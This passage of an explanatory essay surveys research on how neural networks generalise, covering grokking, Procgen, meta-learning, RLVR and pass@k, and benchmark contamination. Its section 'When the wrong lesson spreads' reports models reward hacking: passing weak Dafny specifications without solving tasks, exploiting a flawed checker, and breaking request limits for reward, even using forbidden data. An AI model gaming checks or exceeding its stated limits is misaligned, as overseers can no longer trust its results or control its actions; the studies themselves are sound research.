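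A transformer may still be able to join unfamiliar facts if it writes down the intermediate answer, because it can then go through its lower layers again to look up the second fact. Today's reasoning models write many such steps. Wang and colleagues also got better results on the held-out facts by making different layers share weights. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined a design of that kind and reported less encouraging results for new facts. It found that models follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of cases before and after grokking, and that grokking and acquiring the general mechanism can each happen without the other.

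### Signs of grokking in language model pretraining

Pretraining differs from these experiments because a language model is usually trained on most of its text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They examined ten snapshots from its pretraining and compared samples of the training text with test questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

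A passage counted as memorised once its loss had fallen to a low level and stayed there. Different groups of passages reached that point at different times. Performance on the most closely related test questions improved later, and the delay was longer for material that had taken longer to learn. The model did not begin to generalise on all the material at once.

However, a low loss is weak evidence of memorisation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can become low before the model has read it, because the model has learned enough from similar text. They also gave each snapshot some extra training in following instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

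Muckatira and colleagues tested much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, directly on grammar. The models had to give a higher probability to a correct phrase such as "this sketch" than to an incorrect one such as "this sketches". The researchers searched the training text for the exact phrases and separated the pairs in which at least one phrase appeared from those in which neither did.

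For five points of grammar, including agreement between subject and verb, the main model took 100 to 900 more updates to reach 80 per cent accuracy on new phrases than on phrases that had appeared in its training data. The researchers chose these five from 67 sets of test sentences, mostly by leaving out sets that the model learned too early or too late to measure. A sixth set also met their criteria but showed no delay.

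They compared the delays with those from 1,000 random ways of dividing the same test, which ruled out the sizes of the two groups as the cause. But phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a random division does not control for that, so the models may instead have learned the grammar of common words first.

In both studies, the models were still being trained on new text during the delay, so they had more varied examples as well as more updates. Neither study therefore shows that repetition turns memorised text into a rule. In this respect, pretraining is closer to the experiments in which researchers supplied different cases.

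### More levels instead of more attempts

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues used video games to separate the variety of training from its quantity. They built Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates a practically endless supply of levels with different layouts, graphics and enemies. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels. Every agent played for 200 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels averaged 2 million steps on each, while one with 10,000 levels averaged 20,000.

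In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised training scores, although the agents had less time for each level. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easier levels helped the agents learn harder ones.

In another experiment, the levels always came in the same order, and an agent had to finish one to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the same agents turned out to have learned almost nothing useful. Most older Atari games have the same flaw as tests, because an agent keeps meeting nearly identical situations.

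As in the ring experiment, repetitive practice produced high scores that did not carry over to new cases. But the agents needed thousands of different levels, while people learned the ring rule from 150 trials, partly because of what they already knew. Procgen's new levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, so a good score on them does not show that an agent could cope with a new game.

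### A threshold in the number of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a point at which more feedback of the same kind stops hurting and starts helping. The researchers trained transformers to solve small prediction problems in which the output is a weighted sum of eight input numbers plus random noise. The prompt gives up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs, and the model has to predict the next output without being told the weights. Each set of weights is one task.

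A model can do this well in two ways. The first is to remember all the training tasks, check how well each one fits the examples, and average them, giving more weight to those that fit best. Each task's weight is proportional to e^(−*S*/2*σ*²), where *S* is its total squared error on the examples and *σ*² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. A task with a total squared error of 0.5 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one with 2.5. This is the best possible method for the training tasks, but it does badly on a task unlike any of them.

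The other method, ridge regression, ignores the remembered tasks and works out new weights from the examples alone. It chooses the weights *w* that make

(total squared error on the examples) + *σ*² × (sum of the squared weights in *w*)

as small as possible. This is the best method for tasks in general. The contrast is close to the one Ruthenis draws between matching a problem to stored patterns and building a model of the problem itself.

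Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the first method and could not solve new tasks, while those trained on many behaved almost exactly like ridge regression. The change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, extra examples of the same tasks made a transformer rely more on the tasks it had memorised, whereas above it they brought the transformer closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks. The threshold stayed the same whether the extra examples came from larger batches or longer training.

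Above the threshold, the transformers generalised because training had not fully maximised their accuracy on the training tasks, which would have been slightly higher if they had memorised those tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, as expected, while larger networks raised it, perhaps because they had more room to memorise tasks. The threshold also rises with the number of inputs, so the exact number of tasks does not apply directly to language models. All the tasks also had the same mathematical form, so a new task differed only in its hidden weights.

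### Training a network to learn quickly

Varied training can also teach a network how to learn. In meta-learning, each training task is a small learning problem, and the network does well only if it uses what it discovers during the task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA this way in simulated 3D worlds with more than 10^40 possible tasks.

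Each world has its own rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA may not know these rules, so it has to experiment. It gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at the same task, and remembers the earlier ones during each new attempt. Training selected tasks at the edge of what AdA could already do, because most random tasks were too easy or too hard for it to learn anything from.

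After training, with its weights fixed, AdA attempted new tasks designed by hand. It explored, found a solution and refined it within minutes, adapting about as fast as trained human players. This ability depended on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks, the agent's memory and the method for selecting tasks during training.

AdA needed a vast amount of practice to adapt quickly. During the first 4 billion steps, it also learned from a smaller agent with similar training. Each step covers about 0.13 seconds, so that stage alone amounts to about 17 years of continuous play. The human players also had years of earlier experience, but people adapt to far more than one family of simulated worlds. AdA's new tasks still came from the system of objects and rules it had trained on.

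Someone who learns the verb "to skip" can immediately understand "skip twice" if they know what "twice" means. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability to combine known parts systematically. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a transformer for this ability using an invented language.

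The 25 participants studied 14 examples in which made-up words stood for sequences of coloured circles. Some words named a colour, and others meant repeating or rearranging colours. The participants then translated ten new instructions. The transformer was first trained on many such languages, each with its own randomly generated rules, and then received the same 14 examples in its prompt.

| Measure | People | Transformer |
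|---|---|---|
| New instructions translated exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Instructions that needed longer answers than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in accuracy is less remarkable than it looks, because Lake and Baroni added typical human errors to the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The best version of the transformer made no mistakes on the ten instructions when they took its most probable answer each time. So the experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can combine words systematically, which Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted it could do.

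The network learned this through practice on many languages of the same kind, though, while people had only their ordinary experience of language. On two established tests of the same skill, the method brought errors below 1 per cent. Those results cover new words and new combinations of words but not new sentence structures, where a more general rule would matter most.

A later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, extends this to the effects of practice order. After meta-learning, its networks could combine rules about colours and animals in ways the examples had not shown. Like people, they also did better when examples of the same kind came in blocks rather than mixed together. In the ring experiment, only people had gained from seeing the varied examples first. That difference between people and networks may therefore depend partly on how a network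 has been trained to use its prompt, although the two experiments changed the order in different ways.

### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests that developers have been training networks the wrong way for human-like generalisation. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes using networks far larger than their data seems to require. They would be trained on a small, diverse and carefully filtered dataset, for relatively few updates and with a very high learning rate (the step size in each update). Gwern hopes the large steps would catapult a network past solutions that fit particular examples and into one that generalises well. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training and would memorise little.

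Gwern speculates that the brain may learn this way, but rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right. Learning this way might explain why the brain has so many more connections than language models have weights, yet retains so much less text, and why adults remember almost nothing of their early childhood.

The experiments on small networks give mixed evidence on whether greater size and rougher training help generalisation. In Procgen, larger networks learned faster and generalised better. Power and colleagues found that adding noise to training helped networks generalise, which fits the idea that rougher training avoids narrow solutions. But generalisation also required a learning rate within about a factor of ten, so a very high rate could prevent it. Larger networks memorised faster in Song and Ye's experiments, and in those of Raventós and colleagues they needed more varied tasks before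 they stopped relying on remembered ones. Kim and colleagues got more from limited text by combining large models with strong weight decay, but the gain was far too small to close the gap with people.

None of these experiments combined everything that Gwern recommends. He suggests training models with several trillion weights for relatively few updates, repeatedly raising the learning rate to a high level and lowering it again. He would then test them on difficult arithmetic and the classification of small images, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A fair test would also need comparison models trained in the usual way on the same data with the same amount of computing.

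If Gwern is right, the catapulted model should recall less of its training data and do worse for most of training, but finish well ahead on the difficult and altered cases. If it recalls less but does no better on those cases, the proposal fails. A negative result from a small model would be less decisive because Gwern expects the effect to depend on extreme size, so refuting the idea would be expensive.

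## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Developers of reasoning models have mostly kept ordinary pretraining and then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Each reward carries very little information, yet this stage has driven much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

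### One cycle of training

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem, and a checking program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how each rollout did compared with the rest of its group:

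advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each rollout's tokens in proportion to its advantage.

Suppose that algebra solves the problem, trial and error does not, and the model's first token commits it to one or the other. It chooses algebra with probability *p* = 0.25, where

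*p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*)

and *z* is a number that training can adjust. A rollout that starts with algebra pushes *z* by its advantage times (1 − *p*), and a rollout that starts with trial and error pushes *z* by its advantage times −*p*. If the two correct rollouts used algebra and the six wrong ones did not, the average push is

(2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.43

With a step size of 1, *z* rises from −1.10 to −0.67, which raises the probability of choosing algebra from 25 to 34 per cent. Real updates are much smaller, but training involves many of them.

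The model in this example could do algebra from the start, and the feedback only made it use algebra more often. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so even a mistaken step becomes more probable if the rollout still reaches the right answer.

### Problems that give no signal

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problems that would most extend a model's ability are therefore the ones it can learn least from. A problem that the model always solves has no effect either.

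If each rollout succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Chance of success in each rollout | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 15% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

KataGo had a similar difficulty, because it hardly ever played the positions that would have exposed its mistake about rings. Pretraining does not have this problem, since a model that gives the actual next token a tiny probability still gets a large correction.

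### The pass@k dispute

If RLVR can only reinforce solutions that a model already produces, a trained model should solve few problems that the original could not solve in many attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

A hypothetical base model, meaning a model before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has a 1 per cent chance of solving any given problem. RLVR raises that chance to 60 per cent on nine problems in ten and lowers it to zero on the rest.

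| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 8 | 8% | 90% |
| 64 | 47% | 90% |
| 256 | 92% | 90% |

The base model solves more problems than the trained model once both get 230 attempts at each. The trained model is still far more useful, because people usually want one answer and may have no way to pick the correct one out of 256. But training did not enable it to solve any new problems, and it can no longer solve a tenth of the problems that the base model can.

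Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion weights (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). On mathematics, code and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent as training continued, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. More feedback of the same kind made the model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others.

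This is partly because reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike. Yue and colleagues made one trained model's output more random to compensate, but it still solved fewer problems than its base model over many attempts. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, as expected if it could already produce them, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions that a stronger model wrote, did improve results at every number of attempts.

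Cai and colleagues got a similar result in 2026 with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by half a point on average. In another version, they ran three rounds of reinforcement learning and, before each round, trained each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability. That raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. A few demonstrations can therefore bring problems within reach of RLVR, but in this case the new ideas came from the teacher.

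### More steps and more rollouts

Yue and colleagues did not rule out that much longer training would change the result. The best-known attempt at this is ProRL, in which NVIDIA trained a small model for thousands of steps. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL gave the model abilities beyond those of the base model on some puzzles that the base model did badly on.

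Progress then slowed. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports two runs that continued training from step 3,000, one with the original 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512.

| Continuation from step 3,000 | Extra hours of training | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
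| 16 rollouts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 rollouts per problem | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

NVIDIA concludes that the plateau came from too little exploration, not a basic limit of reinforcement learning. The earlier calculation suggests one reason larger groups help, since a problem with a 1 in 100 chance of success gives a signal in 15 per cent of groups of 16 but in 99 per cent of groups of 512. However, for about the same training time, the improvement over the original method was only about one point. The results are also benchmark scores rather than pass@k curves, so they do not show whether the model gained solutions that its base model lacked.

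### Problems that the base model could not solve

Stronger evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that researchers invented, because pretraining cannot have covered them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a model with 8 billion weights what each function does. They then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

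| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% | not given |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

The model had never practised with three or four functions, so it learned something about combining functions that went beyond the training problems. This skill also transferred to Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown steps, but had not practised combining them, reached 35 per cent on harder Countdown problems after learning to combine string functions.

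Still, the model had not fully learned the rule for combining functions. Its 64 per cent success rate with two functions corresponds to 80 per cent per function. At that rate, it would succeed 51 per cent of the time with three functions and 41 per cent with four, but its actual rates were much lower. The strings may become harder to handle after several changes, but a person who understood the rule could keep going by writing down each result.

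Yuan and colleagues think pass@k studies miss this kind of learning because they use problems the base model already solves within a few hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning on such problems puts little pressure on the model to learn anything else. Training substantially raised pass@k on their hardest problems, where the base model's score was near zero.

Sun and colleagues adapted *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a new programming language for the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights initially solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average chance of success was probably below one in 4,000. Training with ordinary GRPO made no progress.

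The researchers then rewarded partial success first, according to how many test cases a program passed. After about 100 steps they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For roughly 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent, including on the test puzzles. At 768 rollouts a step, the model made about 350,000 attempts in those 450 steps, or more than 450 for each of the 742 training puzzles.

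Sun and colleagues call this sudden jump grokking. However, the small networks already had their training answers right before the jump, while this model failed even its training puzzles until it found a method that worked. On a harder family of puzzles, it never found a complete solution, even when it was rewarded for partial success.

The experiment disproves the claim that RLVR can never take a model past what its base model could do in a practical number of attempts. It also suggests that when RLVR fails to do this, the cause is often a lack of signal.

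### How far the new skills reach

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with another task, in which the model writes a program to simulate objects bouncing inside a container. The model practised on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as a rotating container or added gravity. Before training, it solved almost none of the problems that went beyond the basic level.

| Test after training | Problems solved |
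|---|---|
| New problems at the practised difficulty | 70 to 85% |
| Slightly harder | 50 to 75% |
| Moderately harder | 15 to 50% |
| Much harder | below 10% |
| Two practised features together | 60 to 70% |
| Unusual motion that calls for a different approach | near zero |

The results for combined features conflict with *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test in mathematics by some of the same researchers. In that test, models usually learned two skills separately but failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suspect the models failed because no training problem required combining skills. Sun and colleagues' explanation, which also covers their own result, is that a program can often combine two features by joining two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect the skills.

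Practice on combined problems seems to help models in mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. Models trained on these pairs did much better on chains of three problems than models trained on the original problems. For a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent.

In both *OMEGA* and the bouncing-object task, training helped little on problems that needed a different kind of solution. People are also poor at finding a distant idea without a hint, so this does not by itself show that models generalise worse than people. But it does show a limit to what more practice on the same families of problems can achieve.

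### Choosing between known methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic modulo 11 and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest to do by working backwards.

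One set of models learned only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and a third a random mixture of both. All of them got about 80 per cent right on problems with two to five operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only models levelled off at around 60 per cent and the backward-only models at around 50 per cent, but the models trained on both learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95 per cent.

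The models that could use only one method got better at it, as long as the new problems were harder than those they had already learned from. But further feedback made almost no difference on the type of problem their method was poorly suited to, and no model developed the method it lacked.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues disagree with Yuan and colleagues partly over what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat getting better at combining steps as an improvement to an existing strategy, while Yuan and colleagues call it a new skill. Their results are compatible. In both cases, the model needed the basic steps before reinforcement learning began, and it improved when the training problems went beyond what it had mastered.

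Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning strengthened habits from pretraining even when the rewards were spurious. An improvement after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from being rewarded for correct answers, unless the researchers also train a copy with uninformative rewards for comparison. Yuan and colleagues chose their model partly because earlier work had found it less prone to this problem.

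### What pass@k leaves out

Any fixed number of attempts is an arbitrary cutoff for deciding whether a model has an ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 50 to 60 per cent, pass@256 barely changes, because it was already 99 per cent. If the chance started at one in 10 million, raising it to 60 per cent takes pass@256 from almost zero to 100 per cent. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

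A model can also get a problem right by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would have a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that their base model got right. Of the six clear cases, five included at least one valid solution, so guessing explains little of their result. It explains even less in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

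More importantly, pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve but not how it solves them. One model might raise its pass@256 by learning a template for one more family of problems. A second might learn to apply a general procedure on every attempt instead of one in 50, with no change in its pass@256. The second model's improvement would matter more for most new problems.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build trees of shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and kept having trouble with trees that are deeper on the right, such as 20 − (9 − (6 − 2)), even compared with other trees of the same depth. A single pass@k score would hide both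 the transfer and this weakness.

### Imitation and practice

Reinforcement learning often generalises better than fine-tuning on examples, but the evidence depends on whether the model produced those examples itself. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chu and colleagues that a fine-tuned model can copy surface features of its examples and generalise poorly, especially when the examples are unlike its own output. In the experiment with string functions, the fine-tuned model learned from its own correct solutions and still did much worse than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

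In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on one model with 4 billion weights, using 5,000 examples or requests for each. For chat requests, which have no single correct answer, they scored responses with a reward model, a separate network that has learned to predict which responses people prefer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
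|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| RLVR on mathematics problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat requests | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model got better at mathematics by practising problems but worse after fine-tuning on worked solutions. However, Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model extended the range of problems models could solve, so imitation can add things that a model's own attempts rarely contain.

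### Transfer between subjects

In the table's most surprising result, training on chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. RLVR on mathematics also improved programming, although its training set contained almost no programming problems. It improved conversation only about half as much as training on chat requests did.

This is broad transfer, but training on conversation probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had from pretraining, rather than teaching it mathematics. That is the likelier explanation if very different training produces nearly the same gain. The model also made most of its progress in mathematics and code with only 1,000 requests, which fits this explanation. Yin and colleagues found that it made fewer reasoning errors, so the improvement was not just in how it formatted answers. The reward model may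 also have favoured correct reasoning, even though it was never given the correct answers.

Another sign that RLVR often needs to add little comes from the mathematics of generalisation. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate a guaranteed minimum for a trained model's average reward on new problems. For rewards between 0 and 1 and many rollouts per problem, the guarantee is approximately

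average reward on new problems ≥ average reward in training − √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/*δ*)) / 2*m*]

Here *m* is the number of training problems, *C* is the number of bits needed to record how training changed the weights, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 10,000 training problems and *δ* is 5 per cent. If the change fits into 100 bits, the model can do at most 6.4 percentage points worse on new problems. A model that stored a 10-bit answer to every problem would need 100,000 bits. The formula would then allow a drop of 186 points, so it would guarantee nothing.

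Zhu and colleagues obtained a useful guarantee by training models in the usual way, then teaching each model's improved behaviour to a copy in which very few numbers could change. The copies kept 84 to 97 per cent of the trained models' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 per cent above the base model's. Memorised answers cannot explain these gains, because the changes to the weights are too small to store them.

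The guarantee applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems. For problems from any other source, the researchers have to test the model on a sample with known answers. The guarantee also does not cover ordinary RLVR models, whose changes are far larger. Zhu and colleagues cite other work in which such models fitted their training examples too closely and generalised poorly even within one subject.

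### When the wrong lesson spreads

A rising reward can also be a sign of reward hacking. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language in which software can prove that a program meets a written specification. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but many specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the flawed tasks, a new run that let models revise their work raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The runs differ in other ways, so comparing them does not show exactly how much of the first gain came from reward hacking.

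Damani and colleagues put a deliberate flaw in the checker for a number puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) led the model to exploit the flaw instead of solving the puzzle. They then trained a second network to tell the model's answers from human ones, and gave the model more reward when its correct answers looked human. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, with little exploitation. The human examples contained information about how to solve the puzzle that the checker's verdict did not.

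Models can learn to break rules even when the checker measures their work accurately. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a model had to complete computing jobs with the help of an outside service. The instructions for some tasks limited the number of requests it could make, but nothing prevented the model from exceeding the limit. Extra requests let it do more real work and earn more reward.

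Only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict between the limit and the reward. Early in training, the model broke the limit for profit in 18.8 per cent of test attempts, against 81.3 per cent for a model whose tasks all had the conflict. After 128 updates, the first model's rate reached 97.9 per cent. In the other three-quarters of its tasks, the extra requests were permitted and raised the reward, so the reward never favoured checking the limit. Similarly, the cow network kept its shortcut because it was still rewarded for detecting grass in ordinary photos.

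This behaviour carried over to new tasks of the same kind and to a version set in a workshop, with different names and tools. Shen also found individual examples in outside tests. For instance, a model trained only on resource limits used forbidden data in a prediction task, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

Good behaviour also carried over to new tasks. Shen trained another model with a penalty for breaking any rule. On 32 new tasks in which the rules about evidence changed partway through, it finished without a violation in 89.1 per cent of attempts, against 53.1 per cent for the model without the penalty. Both models did all the required work. They already had the skills the tasks needed, so the penalty only had to change how the model used them. That may be why the good behaviour generalised further than the methods for bouncing objects did.

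### Broad practice or one skill at a time

Dario Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise more widely as developers apply it to more kinds of task. In his interview with Patel, he compared it with pretraining, which began to generalise once developers trained on a wide range of text. The experiments on small networks make this plausible, since transformers in the prediction task switched to a general method once training included enough different tasks.

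Patel sees the same practice environments as a sign of weakness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, developers would not need to train them in advance to use a browser or Excel. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thinks this reply misses why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and then another when the next laboratory prepares its slides differently.

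Patel's argument from developers buying hundreds of different environments is weaker than it looks, because they would also do this if Amodei is right that variety produces general ability. Patel's stronger point is that most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company or situation, which developers cannot supply in advance.

The comparison with pretraining is also imperfect because each new type of RLVR practice needs its own task and a reliable checker, and RLVR gives no signal on a task where every attempt fails. But better pretraining lets a model succeed at least occasionally on more tasks, so RLVR should be able to cover a wider range.

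Patel adds that no public trend for RLVR is as well established as the one for pretraining. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next. A more direct test of Amodei's view would be to measure whether a model that has practised more kinds of task needs fewer rollouts to learn the next one.

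In a small test of variety, Yin and colleagues replaced mathematics problems in training with questions from many subjects, which made little difference to performance in mathematics or code. A model that another team had trained on 46 times as many of these questions did not do much better. But all the training questions had short answers, and the base model already had much of the ability to answer them. Amodei's claim is about a much wider range of tasks, so these results are only weak evidence against it.

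## Testing with new and altered problems

A high score on familiar problems could come from memorised answers, templates or a rule. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing the problems. In one school-level word problem, for example, a cook who can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes has to peel 90 shrimps and then sauté them. This takes 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. With 120 shrimps, it takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes. A model that has memorised the original answer might still give 45, while a model with a template for such problems would substitute 120 and get 60.

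Now suppose half of the 120 shrimps are already peeled. Peeling then takes 10 minutes, so the answer is 50, but a template with no slot for peeled shrimps still gives 60. A model that calculates the time for each job from the number of shrimps that need it gets all three versions right.

| Test | If the model has memorised answers | If it has a template | If it has a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly written problems | It fails | It succeeds when the problem fits a stored pattern | It does as well as on older problems of equal difficulty |
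| New names and numbers | It fails, often by giving the old answer | It succeeds | It succeeds, apart from slips in harder arithmetic |
| A new premise that makes the familiar answer wrong | It gives the old answer | It gives the answer that the familiar pattern produces | It gives the new answer |
| More steps | It fails | It fails once the problem outgrows the slots | Its accuracy declines gradually as slips accumulate |
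| A deliberate search for failures | Failures turn up almost everywhere | Failures share a recognisable cause | Failures are scattered slips, mostly in the hardest calculations |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem can reveal that a model has memorised the answer, but it can't show whether the model has learned a general rule or only a template for that kind of problem. Testing for that requires a new premise, a longer problem or a search for cases where the model fails. Even then, a model that fails may have learned the rule but not applied it, as happened with Claude on Sotala's sliding puzzle.

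### Contamination and freshly written problems

Contamination occurs when the training data contains test problems or close copies of them. GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, has been public since 2021, and its wording and numbers never change. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out that a fixed set like this makes it hard to distinguish reasoning from memorisation or sensitivity to the wording.

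In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, cites that work as evidence that memorisation explains part of the drop in models' performance when school maths problems change.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to recent models. It draws on 23,777 human-written puzzles whose answers were verified by a community of solvers. The main test uses 255 text puzzles, including 56 from after the training cutoff. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8 per cent of the 255 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1 per cent.

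Those totals mix old puzzles with new ones. Comparing the 56 new puzzles with the other 199 would be a better check for contamination, but the samples are small. At about 70 per cent accuracy, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of chance variation) is about 7 percentage points, so a gap would have to reach about 14 points before it was hard to put down to chance.

A new puzzle can also follow an old pattern, so a model that solves it may be reusing a stored template even though it can't have stored the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes, where it solved 84 to 86 per cent, and such puzzles are common on the internet.

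### How large a drop has to be

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on familiar problems and 84 per cent on altered ones. If each set contains *n* independent problems, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/*n* + 0.84 × 0.16/*n*)

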